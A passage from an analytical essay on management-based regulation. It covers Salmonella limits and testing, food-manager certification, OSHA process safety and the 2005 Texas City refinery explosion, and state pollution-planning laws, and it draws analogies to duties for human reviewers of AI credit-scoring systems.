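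The same ambiguity would affect an outcome duty for AI oversight. Suppose a law limited the share of credit decisions that are still wrong after human review. One bank's system gets 50 scores in 1,000 wrong and its reviewers catch 60% of them, which leaves 20. Another bank's system gets 100 in 1,000 wrong and its reviewers catch 80%, which also leaves 20, even though this bank has better reviewers and a worse system. (This ignores any correct scores that the reviewers overturn.) A law meant to secure competent reviewers should measure the share of errors they catch, but the number of wrong decisions is the better measure if the aim is to protect applicants, because a bank can choose its vendor much as a grinder chooses its supplier.

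After the ruling, the USDA kept testing, but bad results were no longer enough to close a plant. Instead, if a grinding plant failed two sets of tests, the department would immediately review its food safety systems in depth, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. The tests can be less precise under this arrangement, because a plant has the chance to explain a bad result.

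### Salmonella limits up to 2026

FSIS has since tried to make some contamination limits binding again. In May 2024, it declared that certain breaded stuffed chicken products, which contain raw chicken but can look cooked, were adulterated if they had at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one living bacterium that can multiply) of Salmonella per gram. This seems to avoid the difficulty in Supreme Beef, because it makes the contaminated product itself illegal, wherever the bacteria came from.

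FSIS planned to start testing the raw chicken that goes into these products in May 2025, then postponed the start to November. In December it postponed testing again without setting a new date. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) explains that the test was unreliable close to the limit of 1 unit per gram. If a sample contained 0.9 units per gram, which is legal, the test had a 75% chance of reporting at least 1. At 0.5 units, the chance was 40%. Consumer groups were still pressing the department about the delay in June 2026, when Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) listed the missed dates.

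FSIS had previously tested only for the presence of a pathogen when deciding whether a product was adulterated, so it had not needed to measure a quantity this precisely. It could reduce false positives by acting only on readings well above the limit, but it would then miss more products that exceeded the limit. Delay is also a problem, because in the meantime the limit is set but nobody from the agency checks whether products meet it.

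A pass mark for AI overseers would need the same care. If a law required reviewers to catch 80% of errors, and a bank tested each of them with 50 planted errors, a reviewer who actually catches 75% would pass by luck about one time in four, and one who catches 85% would fail about one time in eight. The bank could make the test more reliable by planting more errors or retesting people near the pass mark, but a regulator that wanted to dismiss reviewers because of one test would be making FSIS's mistake.

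In August 2024, FSIS proposed a much broader rule, which would have treated raw chicken and some raw turkey products as adulterated above certain levels of Salmonella. According to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, the threshold was ten units per gram, or any detectable amount of the most virulent types. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after receiving 7,089 comments, most of them from organised letter-writing campaigns. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) lists the agency's legal authority, the proposed levels and the burden on small producers among the most disputed issues.

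FSIS had also considered regulating the slaughterhouse's inputs directly, by setting a limit for arriving birds. It decided that research did not yet support any particular threshold, and many small producers and processors said that the burden would be overwhelming. FSIS said in its *Special Alert* (2025) that it would instead consider whether to update its existing poultry standards.

Those standards remain, and FSIS publishes how individual plants perform against them. It updated each plant's category on 5 June 2026, according to that day's *Constituent Update* (FSIS, 2026). Publication can put pressure on a plant without closing it, because supermarkets can see which suppliers do badly. To find out whether publication reduces contamination, researchers would need to compare plants whose results became public with similar plants whose results did not.

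On 26 June 2026, FSIS announced a voluntary pilot for raw poultry plants. A plant can measure Salmonella at successive stages of production, which FSIS calls biomapping, or add a validated critical control point to its HACCP plan. In return, it can ask to do some routine sampling less often. Biomapping could supply the comparison that was missing in Supreme Beef, because it shows where contamination enters and decreases.

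To count a measure as "validated", a plant needs scientific support that it controls Salmonella under specified conditions, and must then demonstrate that it can achieve the intended result in the plant's own building (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 10 July 2026). The equivalent for training would be to choose a course that had worked in an experiment and then check that it also worked on the bank's own reviewers. The duty would still concern the process, but an attendance sheet would no longer be enough to meet it.

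Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, says that plants in the pilot can also have their compliance judged over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52. A shorter period reveals a sudden problem sooner, but it contains fewer samples, and a plant's bad results stop counting against it more quickly.

In *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, Marler complains that FSIS is measuring contamination while putting off a decision about how much to allow. That fairly describes a voluntary pilot, but FSIS's trouble with the stuffed chicken test suggests that it needs better measurements before it can enforce a limit.

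### Three ways to demonstrate knowledge

HACCP plans and Salmonella limits apply to food and the firms that make it. The FDA's Food Code, a model that states and localities adopt in their own versions, also covers individual competence. Whoever is in charge of a restaurant during an inspection must demonstrate knowledge of how to prevent foodborne disease in one of three ways. They can have no violations of the most important rules during the inspection, hold a certificate from an accredited programme that includes a test, or correctly answer the inspector's questions about their own operation.

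A clean inspection is evidence only of how the kitchen performed that day. A manager who does not know the safe temperature for chicken may pass because the cook does, or because the inspector came before the lunch rush. The manager's certificate is evidence of knowledge, but that knowledge may have faded since the test. The inspector's questions test what the manager knows now about the food this kitchen serves, though one inspector may ask harder questions than another.

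Because any one of the three is enough, a manager whose kitchen has just failed on an important point can still demonstrate knowledge by showing a certificate. The restaurant must still correct the violation, but the code accepts either knowledge or conduct as proof of competence. If a law on AI oversight copied this rule, a bank whose reviewers had a poor catch rate could use their certificates to show that they were competent. Requiring both knowledge and good performance would close that gap. Since 2017, the Food Code itself has called for the person in charge to be certified in all but low-risk establishments.

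### Certified managers and safer kitchens

Restaurants with certified managers seem to be safer. Hedberg and colleagues (2006) compared 22 American restaurants that had had outbreaks of foodborne illness with 347 that had not. A certified kitchen manager worked at 32% of the outbreak restaurants and 71% of the others. Cates and colleagues (2009) looked at 8,338 routine inspections of 4,461 restaurants in Iowa and found that restaurants with a certified manager present were less likely to have critical violations in most categories.

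Neither study assigned certificates at random, so restaurants with certified managers may have differed from the others in other ways. An owner who pays for certification may also buy better refrigerators and hire more experienced cooks. Suppose half of restaurants are careful, with an outbreak rate of 1%, and half are careless, with a rate of 4%. If 80% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones have a certified manager, and certification has no effect, 40% of the restaurants with outbreaks will have a certified manager, compared with about 55% of those without. Hedberg and colleagues found a larger gap, but stronger self-selection could produce a larger gap too.

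In their study, having a certified manager made no significant difference to whether an infected worker had contributed to an outbreak, which suggests a limit to what certification can do. A manager can know that a sick cook should go home and still keep the cook at work, because nobody else can cover the shift or because the cook cannot afford to lose the pay. Similarly, a harder examination would not help a bank reviewer who recognises a bad score but has 40 more files to finish by five o'clock.

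Studies of ordinary kitchen staff measure conduct more directly. Roberts and colleagues (2008) tested and observed about 400 restaurant employees before or after food safety training. Knowledge and behaviour both improved overall, but of the individual practices, only handwashing improved significantly. They concluded that knowledge alone does not always improve behaviour. As with the early HACCP figures, this before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and people may wash their hands more often when a researcher is watching.

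A regulator could learn more by requiring certification in some randomly chosen districts a year before the rest, then comparing inspection results and outbreaks. The inspectors would have to not know which managers were certified, since seeing a certificate may make them more lenient. The same design would work for AI overseers, with the regulator measuring how many planted errors they catch instead of inspecting kitchens. It would be easiest to carry out before the law required everyone to be certified.

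## Chemical process safety and the Texas City explosion

Unlike the seafood rule, the American rule on preventing chemical disasters requires employers to find out whether each worker understood the training, and to record how they found out.

Two disasters led to the rule. In 1984, a toxic release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. Congress responded in 1990 by telling the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write rules protecting workers from such accidents and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules protecting the public.

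### The 1992 rule and its training clause

OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) covers sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Its purpose is to prevent catastrophic releases or limit their consequences, according to the current text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

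Coglianese and Lazer explain that OSHA's rule requires a firm to analyse what could go wrong in each of its processes and how to prevent it. The firm must then write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify them every year, and audit its own compliance every three years. The rule is management-based because OSHA does not specify what equipment to use or set an acceptable accident rate. It governs more than 25,000 sites, from refineries to wastewater plants.

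Paragraph (g), the training clause, requires operators to learn about a process, its procedures and its hazards before they start running it. They must have refresher training at least every three years, so that each "understands and adheres to" the current procedures. The employer must also "ascertain" that each operator has received and understood the training, and record the operator's identity, the date, and "the means used to verify" understanding.

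EPA's parallel rule, which covers more than 15,000 sites, has almost the same sentence. In the version J. J. Keller prints, the only real difference is that the duty falls on the "owner or operator" instead of the employer. The two agencies coordinated their programmes so that a firm could satisfy both with one management system.

This sentence puts a duty to achieve a result inside a rule about procedure. An employer has not complied if an operator it trained plainly did not understand the training, however good the attendance records are. OSHA reads the requirement this way in its guidance, which expects employers to set goals for the training and then evaluate whether employees understood the subjects or acquired the skills. But the rule sets no pass mark, and the employer chooses the test. The employer's record must name the method, such as an oral test, but need not include the questions,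 answers or score.

Another limit of the clause is that the operator only has to understand "the training", which the employer also designs. If the training leaves out a hazard, an operator can understand all of it and still not know about the hazard. Something close to this happened at Texas City.

### Three hours at the control board

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

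The accident began in a 52-metre distillation tower, which split a petrol-like liquid into a lighter and a heavier part. Staff were restarting it after a month of maintenance. The board operator, who ran the controls, sat in a control room some distance away and depended on a screen to know what was happening in the tower.

Overnight, another crew had filled the tower to about 4 metres. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, so it could not show how far above that range the liquid had risen. The night operator who filled the tower left early, and the log contained one vague line about the work.

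The day crew resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve at the bottom of the tower shut. The board operator believed a colleague had told him not to send the heavy liquid to storage, but the colleague believed he had been talking about the light liquid. For about three hours, liquid went into the tower and almost none came out.

During that time the gauge showed the level gradually falling from 97% of its range to 79%. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about 2.4 metres of liquid, but the tower held 48 metres.

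By then the crew had noticed that nothing was leaving the tower, and the board operator had begun to open the outlet valve. This was the right thing to do, but it came too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated up faster, expanded and spilled over the top. Relief valves sent the overflow to a drum with a stack open to the air, and the liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m.

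### What the operator needed to understand

Simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem. The pumps were adding about 20,000 barrels a day, which raises the level in a tower of this width by almost 12 metres an hour if nothing leaves. By 11:16 a.m., 85 minutes after the restart, the level should have risen nearly 17 metres from its original 4, to nearly 21 metres. The CSB later calculated that it was about 20 metres at that time, while the gauge showed 2.6 metres.

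The board operator did not know about the original 4 metres, and a faulty flow meter indicated that about 4,100 barrels a day were leaving. Even at that false rate, the level should have been rising by more than 9 metres an hour, and he knew he had shut the outlet valve. He therefore had the information to see that the falling level on the gauge was wrong. Accepting the reading fits the definition of automation bias, although the machine was only a badly calibrated level sensor.

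A second, less obvious clue was the silence of the tower's separate high-level alarm, which was set to sound at a height equal to about 78% on the gauge. The gauge read 97%, so either it or the alarm had to be wrong. But the operators did not know the alarm's setting, because BP had left it out of the procedure, the control data and the training materials. The board operator took the silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

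The screen displayed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on separate pages and did not calculate the difference, which made it less likely that anyone would think to subtract one from the other. British investigators had criticised a similar display after a refinery explosion at Milford Haven in 1994 and recommended that control systems show an overview of the whole process, with summaries of what goes in and out.

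### How BP trained and tested its operators

The board operator had six years' experience at the controls and had taken part in four startups in the previous five years. He had completed a five-week basic course, a two-day troubleshooting course, computer lessons and on-the-job training.

None of this training prepared him for an overfilled tower. The CSB found no sign that the basic course covered the flow calculation or the danger of a high liquid level. The troubleshooting course, which was not specific to any unit, covered neither. In the computer lessons, operators read a procedure and answered multiple-choice questions, such as which condition a particular alarm indicates. On-the-job training covered whatever happened during the trainee's shifts, and startups were rare.

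The crew had learned from experience that if the liquid level in the tower fell too low, the flow to a furnace could stop and damage the furnace, so operators deliberately kept the level high. In 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including the last one, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. Until that March, overfilling the bottom of the tower had prevented trouble without causing a disaster. A law that accepts years of experience as proof of competence would have judged this crew competent.

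In April 2004, an experienced process technician at the refinery gave the board operator an oral test and certified that he had the knowledge to carry out a startup. The operator's previous startup refresher was a computer course in February 2000, more than four years earlier, though the rule allows a gap of no more than three. But after the test, BP could record his name, the date and "oral test", the three items the training clause requires.

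The problem began before the test, in BP's hazard analysis of the unit, which had not identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid out of the stack. As a result, neither BP's list of safe operating limits nor its training covered a high liquid level in the tower, although the OSHA rule requires limits for such things. A strict test of everything BP had taught would have missed the most important gap in the operator's knowledge. The bank's tests would likewise miss any scoring fault that nobody had identified.

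### Records that showed competence and care

The CSB describes a "check the box" mentality at the refinery. The table compares some of the records with what investigators or BP's auditors found.

| What the record showed | What investigators or auditors found |
|---|---|
| Managers completed 100% of operators' appraisals in 2003 and 2004 | In 2004, only 25% of the unit's operators had annual appraisals |
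| The unit had a programme of emergency discussion drills | Audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of one |
| All control valves worked before the startup | Operators had told the supervisor who signed this that one valve did not move |
| Staff had checked the alarms and instruments | A supervisor had stopped the checks because the unit was starting up |
| Staffing was adequate for the startup | A trainee ticked this on his trainer's orders, and nobody had analysed staffing |
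| The startup procedure was up to date | It left out years of changes to the equipment and the way people used it |

An inspector who read only the left-hand column would have had little reason to worry. These records are worse evidence than the bank's attendance sheets, which at least show accurately who attended.

Other records were accurate and alarming. The company's training system showed that nobody certified to run the control board had completed more than 44% of the training. The control computer had stored data on all 19 startups, and in only one did the level stay within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limit. Engineers and supervisors told CSB that they were unaware of these deviations. BP already had good evidence that its operators were undertrained and its startups were going wrong, but managers did not act on it, so better records alone would not have been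 enough.

OSHA did not find the problems either. It had inspected the refinery several times before 2005, mostly after deaths, but had not planned an inspection to check compliance with the process safety rule. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest OSHA had ever issued. Defenders of process duties can fairly reply that BP did not follow the rule, so the rule itself did not fail. But OSHA, like the USDA, had too few inspectors with the expertise to enforce it.

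### What better training could have prevented

Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports that BP's own investigators named four factors without which the accident would not have happened. One combined the startup procedures with the "application of knowledge and skills". BP also emphasised that the explosion would not have occurred if staff had followed the procedures. CSB accepts that operators made mistakes but puts much more weight on the conditions they worked in, since people had departed from the same outdated procedure in most earlier startups and managers had not objected.

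An operator trained to compare inflow with outflow could plausibly have caught the error by mid-morning. Training on the gauge's limits could have given the operator a reason to distrust it, and training on the danger of a high liquid level might have led them to stop the feed when the pressure first rose. The crew instead treated the high pressure as a separate problem and released it through a vent.

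Using a simulator, trainers could have set a false level reading and watched whether the operator noticed, which is the refinery equivalent of a planted error. A 2001 review had called for a simulator or an effective programme of drills, and BP's training department had been asking for simulators since 2000. The head of the department later cited cost as the obstacle, and wrote that BP could have bought several simulators for every unit with the money the accident cost.

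But the crew's knowledge was only part of the problem. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and usually slept five to six hours a night. The CSB estimates that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep and thinks fatigue helped keep the crew focused on the pressure rather than its cause. If he had passed a demanding exam after a week's rest, the result would have overstated what he could do that morning.

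The board operator also had too much to do. By BP's estimate, running his three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and a startup added far more work. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for startups. The only supervisor on duty who had experience with the unit left before 11 a.m. because of a family emergency, and BP did not replace him.

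Some failures were outside the operators' control. BP knew before the startup that the level gauge was faulty but postponed the repair because there was not enough time in the schedule. The glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. The stack had no flare to burn off escaping vapour, although BP's engineers had proposed one in 2002. BP had also put office trailers as close as 37 metres to the drum. All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near those trailers, and none was needed for the startup. If the trailers had been elsewhere, the same mistakes at the control board would probably have killed far fewer people, and perhaps nobody.

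A law requiring operators to prove their competence would therefore have addressed one important cause of the accident but not the deadliest ones, such as where the trailers were placed. If BP's operators had needed to pass an outside examination, as operators at American nuclear plants must, the company might have had to restore some of the training it had cut.

The cuts also show how managers can treat a legal minimum as a maximum. In 1999, BP's executives in London wanted fixed costs cut by 25%, and the refinery's managers agreed to eliminate all training that OSHA did not require, supposedly for the short term. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. In 2003 and 2004, the unit's budget still covered only initial training and the refreshers that OSHA required, with nothing to improve the skills of current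 operators. The rule still probably saved some training that BP would otherwise have cut.

### Whether the rules reduced accidents

Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the OSHA and EPA rules improved safety practices, and support for the rules from both industry and unions. Their main figure on results is that damage claims in the chemical industry fell 40% between 1987 and 1997. Like their food safety figures, it does not control for other causes.

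The dates make it hard to credit the rules with the decline. OSHA's rule took effect in 1992, halfway through the period, and EPA adopted its rule only in 1996. If claims fell at a steady rate over the ten years, they had already dropped by more than a fifth before the first rule applied, and the same trend would have brought the total to 40% even if neither rule had any effect. Firms may have acted early because OSHA announced its plans in 1990, but they may also have acted because of Bhopal, their insurers or the fear of lawsuits.

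Damage claims are also a poor measure of what the rules are for, because they measure money rather than lives and a few large accidents can dominate them. Texas City alone caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

Disasters are rare, which makes it hard to judge a rule by counting them. Suppose there were 12 in the five years before a rule and six in the five years after it. If the rule had done nothing, each of the 18 disasters would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in four. A single site has too few disasters to judge its safety this way. A refinery that has gone 20 years without a major explosion may be very safe or just lucky.

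This is why a regulator cannot rely on requiring firms to avoid disasters and checking the results each year. It can punish a firm after an explosion, but it needs some other measure to identify which firms are at risk of one.

An outcome measure can do harm if it measures the wrong outcome. BP and OSHA both relied on the rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts. In 2004, Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history, close to one third of the average for refineries, yet three major accidents there killed three people that year. Injuries are easy to count, but their rate is almost no help in telling whether a tower is about to overflow. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so the low rate helped to keep inspectors away.

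Near misses would have been more informative. The CSB found eight serious releases from the same drum and stack between 1994 and 2004, two of which caught fire. The refinery's owners investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, and three do not appear in any incident database. Near misses are common enough to compare from year to year, but firms that look hard for them will appear more dangerous than firms that ignore them. A regulator that penalised high numbers would therefore discourage firms from reporting them.

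Researchers could also use near misses to run a better study of the rule itself. The rule applies only above a set quantity of each chemical, so they could compare sites just over the threshold with sites just under it, if both groups recorded releases in the same way. They would have to watch for firms that kept their stocks low to escape the rule. Smaller stocks might make a site safer, but that would not show that hazard analysis or training works.

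Lessons from one accident do not automatically reach other plants, even within the same company. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, connects it with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

### The environmental rule since 2024

EPA added requirements to its rule in 2017, repealed several of the main ones in 2019, and brought in a broader set in March 2024. The 2024 version includes provisions on analysing safer technologies, involving employees, preparing for emergencies and giving information to the public. Some states and industry groups challenged it in court, and in December 2024 EPA refused an industry request to reconsider it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

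On 24 February 2026, under the next administration, the agency published *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to undo or revise much of the 2024 rule. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), counts 14 substantive issues in the proposal and describes its aim as reducing burdens and bringing the rule closer to OSHA's. In August, after the comment period had closed, the firm expected a final rule before the end of the year.

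The 2024 rule makes firms report why they have rejected certain recommendations from their own hazard analyses, including those about natural hazards, loss of power and siting. According to Williams Mullen, EPA's proposal would drop this requirement. The requirement would not have revealed every problem at Texas City in 2005, since BP's hazard analysis missed the overfilling and the advice about simulators and extra staff came from other reviews. But it is one of the few provisions that would let an outsider compare what a firm's experts advised with what its managers did.

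EPA estimates that the changes would save firms about $235 million to $242 million a year. It justifies them partly by saying it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards have reduced accidental releases or would do so. Such data would be hard to find even if the standards worked, because accidents are rare and firms do not record many of their near misses.

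## Pollution planning in Massachusetts and other American states

Refinery explosions are rare, but thousands of factories release toxic chemicals every year, and large American manufacturers have to report how much. Researchers can therefore test whether requiring firms to plan changes how much they release. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is a useful case because it requires firms to write a plan but not to follow it, whereas the food and chemical safety rules require both.

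### A plan that nobody has to follow

The act covers plants that handle large amounts of listed chemicals. Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021) sets the initial threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for a substance that a plant manufactures or processes, or 1,000 pounds for a "higher hazard substance". According to *Chemical Legislation in Massachusetts*, a law firm's summary, plants above a threshold must write a plan, report on each listed chemical every year and pay an annual fee.

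Suppose a paint maker mixes 40,000 pounds of toluene, a toxic solvent, into its products each year. It has to trace the toluene through the plant, from delivery to the paint tins and the air above the mixing tanks. It then has to look for ways to use less and work out what each would cost. If it finds that lids on the tanks would pay for themselves within a year, it is still allowed to leave the tanks open. The plan is confidential, so the plant's neighbours cannot complain that the company ignored it.

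The law gives little detail about what makes a plan good enough. It requires "a comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of technologies, procedures and training programmes that might reduce toxics use, and the state's regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find and evaluate options. Coglianese and Lazer contrast this with EPA's rule on chemical accidents, which lists eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover. An inspector can easily see whether the paint maker has a plan, but would need to know a lot about paint to judge whether the company had looked hard enough for options.

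Massachusetts delegates much of that judgment to specialists. A state-authorised toxics use reduction planner must certify that each plan meets the state's criteria. Planners who want to certify plans for any company must take a course and pass an examination. A plant's own employee can qualify through relevant experience instead, but may then certify plans only for that employer. Planners must maintain their certification through continuing education.

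The state therefore tests the competence of the person who approves the plan but does not require the plant to achieve any results. If a law on AI oversight copied this design, a certified specialist would have to approve the bank's plan for catching faulty credit scores, but the bank's 40 reviewers could go untested and the bank would not have to carry out the plan.

The planner's examination also tests only knowledge. A planner may know every substitute for toluene and still approve a weak plan, because the firm employs the planner or pays the fee. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers probably have an incentive to please their clients by being lenient. The regulator then has to work out whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the certifier should have noticed. The risk of losing a certificate would give planners a reason to be strict, but only if the state checked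 some of the plans itself.

### When a duty to plan is enough

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when a law can work even if it lets firms ignore their own plans. In the model, a firm first decides whether to plan by comparing the cost of planning with what it expects to gain. Once it has a plan, it knows what each measure would cost or save, and decides whether to go ahead.

Suppose the paint maker sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000. If planning costs $60,000, the company will plan without being told to. If planning costs $150,000, the company expects to lose $50,000, so it will plan only if it expects to lose more than that by refusing. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $250,000. But if the company then finds the $1 million change,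 it will make the change without being forced to.

Now suppose the plan shows that a safer solvent would cost the company $300,000 more than it saved, but would prevent $2 million of harm to people nearby. Society would gain from the switch, but the company will not make it unless it expects to lose more than $300,000 by refusing. A duty to plan would therefore not change what the factory emits, however well the plan described the safer solvent.

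The model produces four combinations.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases, including food safety, neither planning nor acting on the plan is profitable for firms. The Massachusetts act is based on the assumption that planning does not look profitable in advance, but that many of the measures it uncovers will be. The state's environmental agency described planning as a way to find reductions that "make economic sense" for the plants.

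A law that requires firms to carry out their plans, but not to make any, can discourage planning. In their example, Coglianese and Lazer add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure the regulator will force on the firm at a cost of $2 million. This turns an expected gain of $100,000 into an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of planning, so the firm is better off not planning. A bank would have the same reason not to look for weaknesses in its reviewers' work if the law required it to fix any it found but not to search for them.

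In AI oversight, a planning duty might be enough to address errors that cost the bank money, such as approving a loan that the applicant cannot repay. It would do less about wrongful refusals, because they mostly harm the applicant.

In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of Massachusetts plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. That fits the theory, but the 80% would include a plant that fixed one leaking valve and shelved ten larger projects, or one that had meant to fix the valve anyway.

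### Massachusetts and its neighbours

In Massachusetts, firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999, and the state claimed that the act was at least partly responsible. The fall in emissions was larger than the national average, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also beat that average without comparable planning programmes.

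Suppose emissions in a similar neighbouring state fell by 75% over the same years. If Massachusetts would have followed the same path without the act, its emissions would have dropped from 100 units to 25 instead of to 13. The act would then account for 12 of the 87 units cut. That would still be worthwhile, since the state would be emitting about half as much as it would have otherwise, but most of the decline would have happened anyway. A single neighbour could be unusual, so a convincing study needs many states and many plants.

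### Fourteen states and 31,000 plants

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared how pollution changed at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws, much as Minor and Parrett did for illnesses from juice.

The figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants publicly report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. Bennear examined how many pounds each plant released, how many chemicals it reported, and whether it practised source reduction, preventing waste by changing materials, products or processes.

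Plants under planning laws cut their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to practise source reduction. The difference in releases was 30%, according to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the research project that produced Bennear's article. The analysis allowed for differences between plants and firms, other regulations, residents' attitudes to the environment, and changes over time unrelated to the planning laws.

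"30% more" is ambiguous. If other plants cut their releases by 20%, it could mean that plants with planning laws cut theirs by 26%, or that they released about 30% less than they otherwise would have. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash give Bennear's result as an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. On the first reading, plants without planning laws would have had to cut about 200,000 pounds each, which is hard to believe because the average plant in a similar dataset released about 252,000 pounds a year. The second reading is more plausible, and it makes the effect of planning substantial.

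A single average does not show whether the effect lasted. Managers may make the cheap reductions, such as putting lids on tanks, under their first plan and find little more to do in later ones. Releases would then stay lower without falling any further. The effect could also fade if managers took the first plan seriously but just copied it two years later, as Coglianese warned in his essay on AI. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to estimate the effect for each year after a law came into force.

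*The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* helps show whether 30% is realistic. In it, Ranson, Cox and colleagues analysed 334,000 source reduction projects that American plants reported between 1991 and 2012. They compared each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, and then with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of its target chemical by 9 to 16% in the year it began.

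If the effects of successive projects multiply, a plant would need two to four extra projects on each chemical to cut its releases by 30%. Some plants may well have done that much, or made a few unusually effective changes, but that is a lot to expect of the average plant under a law that requires only a plan. So the true effect of the planning laws could be smaller than Bennear's estimate.

Ranson and colleagues also found that projects that changed the raw materials led to large reductions, while those that improved inventory control had no detectable effect. A regulator that counted projects would give a plant the same credit for both.

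### A smaller estimate from a broader set of programmes

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced annual releases by 11 to 15%. One extra project per chemical could produce a reduction of about that size, based on the figures from Ranson and colleagues.

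The two estimates can both be correct because the studies measured different things. Bennear studied states that made planning compulsory. Bui and Kapon studied programmes that offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or that charged filing fees and penalised plants for failing to report. Bui and Kapon also included only plants that had to report in all 16 years, which excludes plants that opened or closed during that period.

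They found that advice from one state's programme also helped plants elsewhere, mostly through contacts within an industry. Such spillovers would make Bennear's method understate the benefit. If planning laws cut releases by 30% in the states that had them and by 10% elsewhere, because firms copied one another, comparing the two groups would show a benefit of only 20 percentage points.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. In an earlier version of this work, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), average releases per plant were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a programme than before. The estimated effect of the state programmes was about 12% once the analysis accounted for the federal pollution prevention law and for differences between plants, industries and years.

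Bui cites Bennear's article and a 2003 study by Stafford in a survey of earlier research on such programmes, and finds much of that research unconvincing. Bui's main complaints are that plants face several overlapping regulations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one, and that poor data have forced researchers to rely on weak comparisons.

### States that were already different

States did not adopt these programmes at random. In Bui's data, plants in states that acted before 1990 released on average 60% as much pollution as plants in states that acted after 1990. The early states may have had cleaner industries, or voters who cared more about pollution.

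Bennear's method compares changes in releases, so it still works if states started at different levels, but not if their releases were on different trends. Suppose releases were already falling by 8% a year in states that were about to pass planning laws and by 4% a year elsewhere. After five years they would have fallen by 34% in the first group and 18% in the second, even if nobody had written a plan. Bennear controlled for residents' preferences and other regulations, which reduces this risk, but no list of controls can cover everything that makes a state pass an environmental law.

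Federal air pollution law makes it particularly hard to isolate the effect of state planning laws. Bui and Kapon calculate that substances regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of all reported releases by weight. If planning states had more of the industries that the act affected, their releases would have fallen faster even without planning laws. Researchers can try to exclude those substances, but the federal register mislabels many of them. All 17 chemicals in one well-known voluntary programme fell under the act, but the register marked only two of them as regulated by it.

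Bui and Kapon corrected these errors and found that technical assistance reduced releases only of substances that no conventional regulation covered. This makes sense if firms had already done what the stricter rules required. It also suggests that planning and advice may matter most where the law sets no limit.

### Self-reported releases and the reporting threshold

Plants report their own pollution figures, and Bui notes that regulators cannot verify them. Reported releases tended to rise in states that charged filing fees, which may mean that plants reported more honestly, not that they polluted more. Penalties for failing to report had little effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor.

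Planning laws may change how plants estimate their releases, which could bias a study of these laws in either direction. A paint maker that traces its toluene for the first time may find that far more evaporates than it had thought, so its reported releases would rise just as the law began to work. Or it may switch to an estimation method that happens to give a lower figure. The evidence on source reduction does not remove the doubt, because plants also report their own projects, and a manager who has just written a pollution plan may be more likely to describe routine maintenance as pollution prevention.

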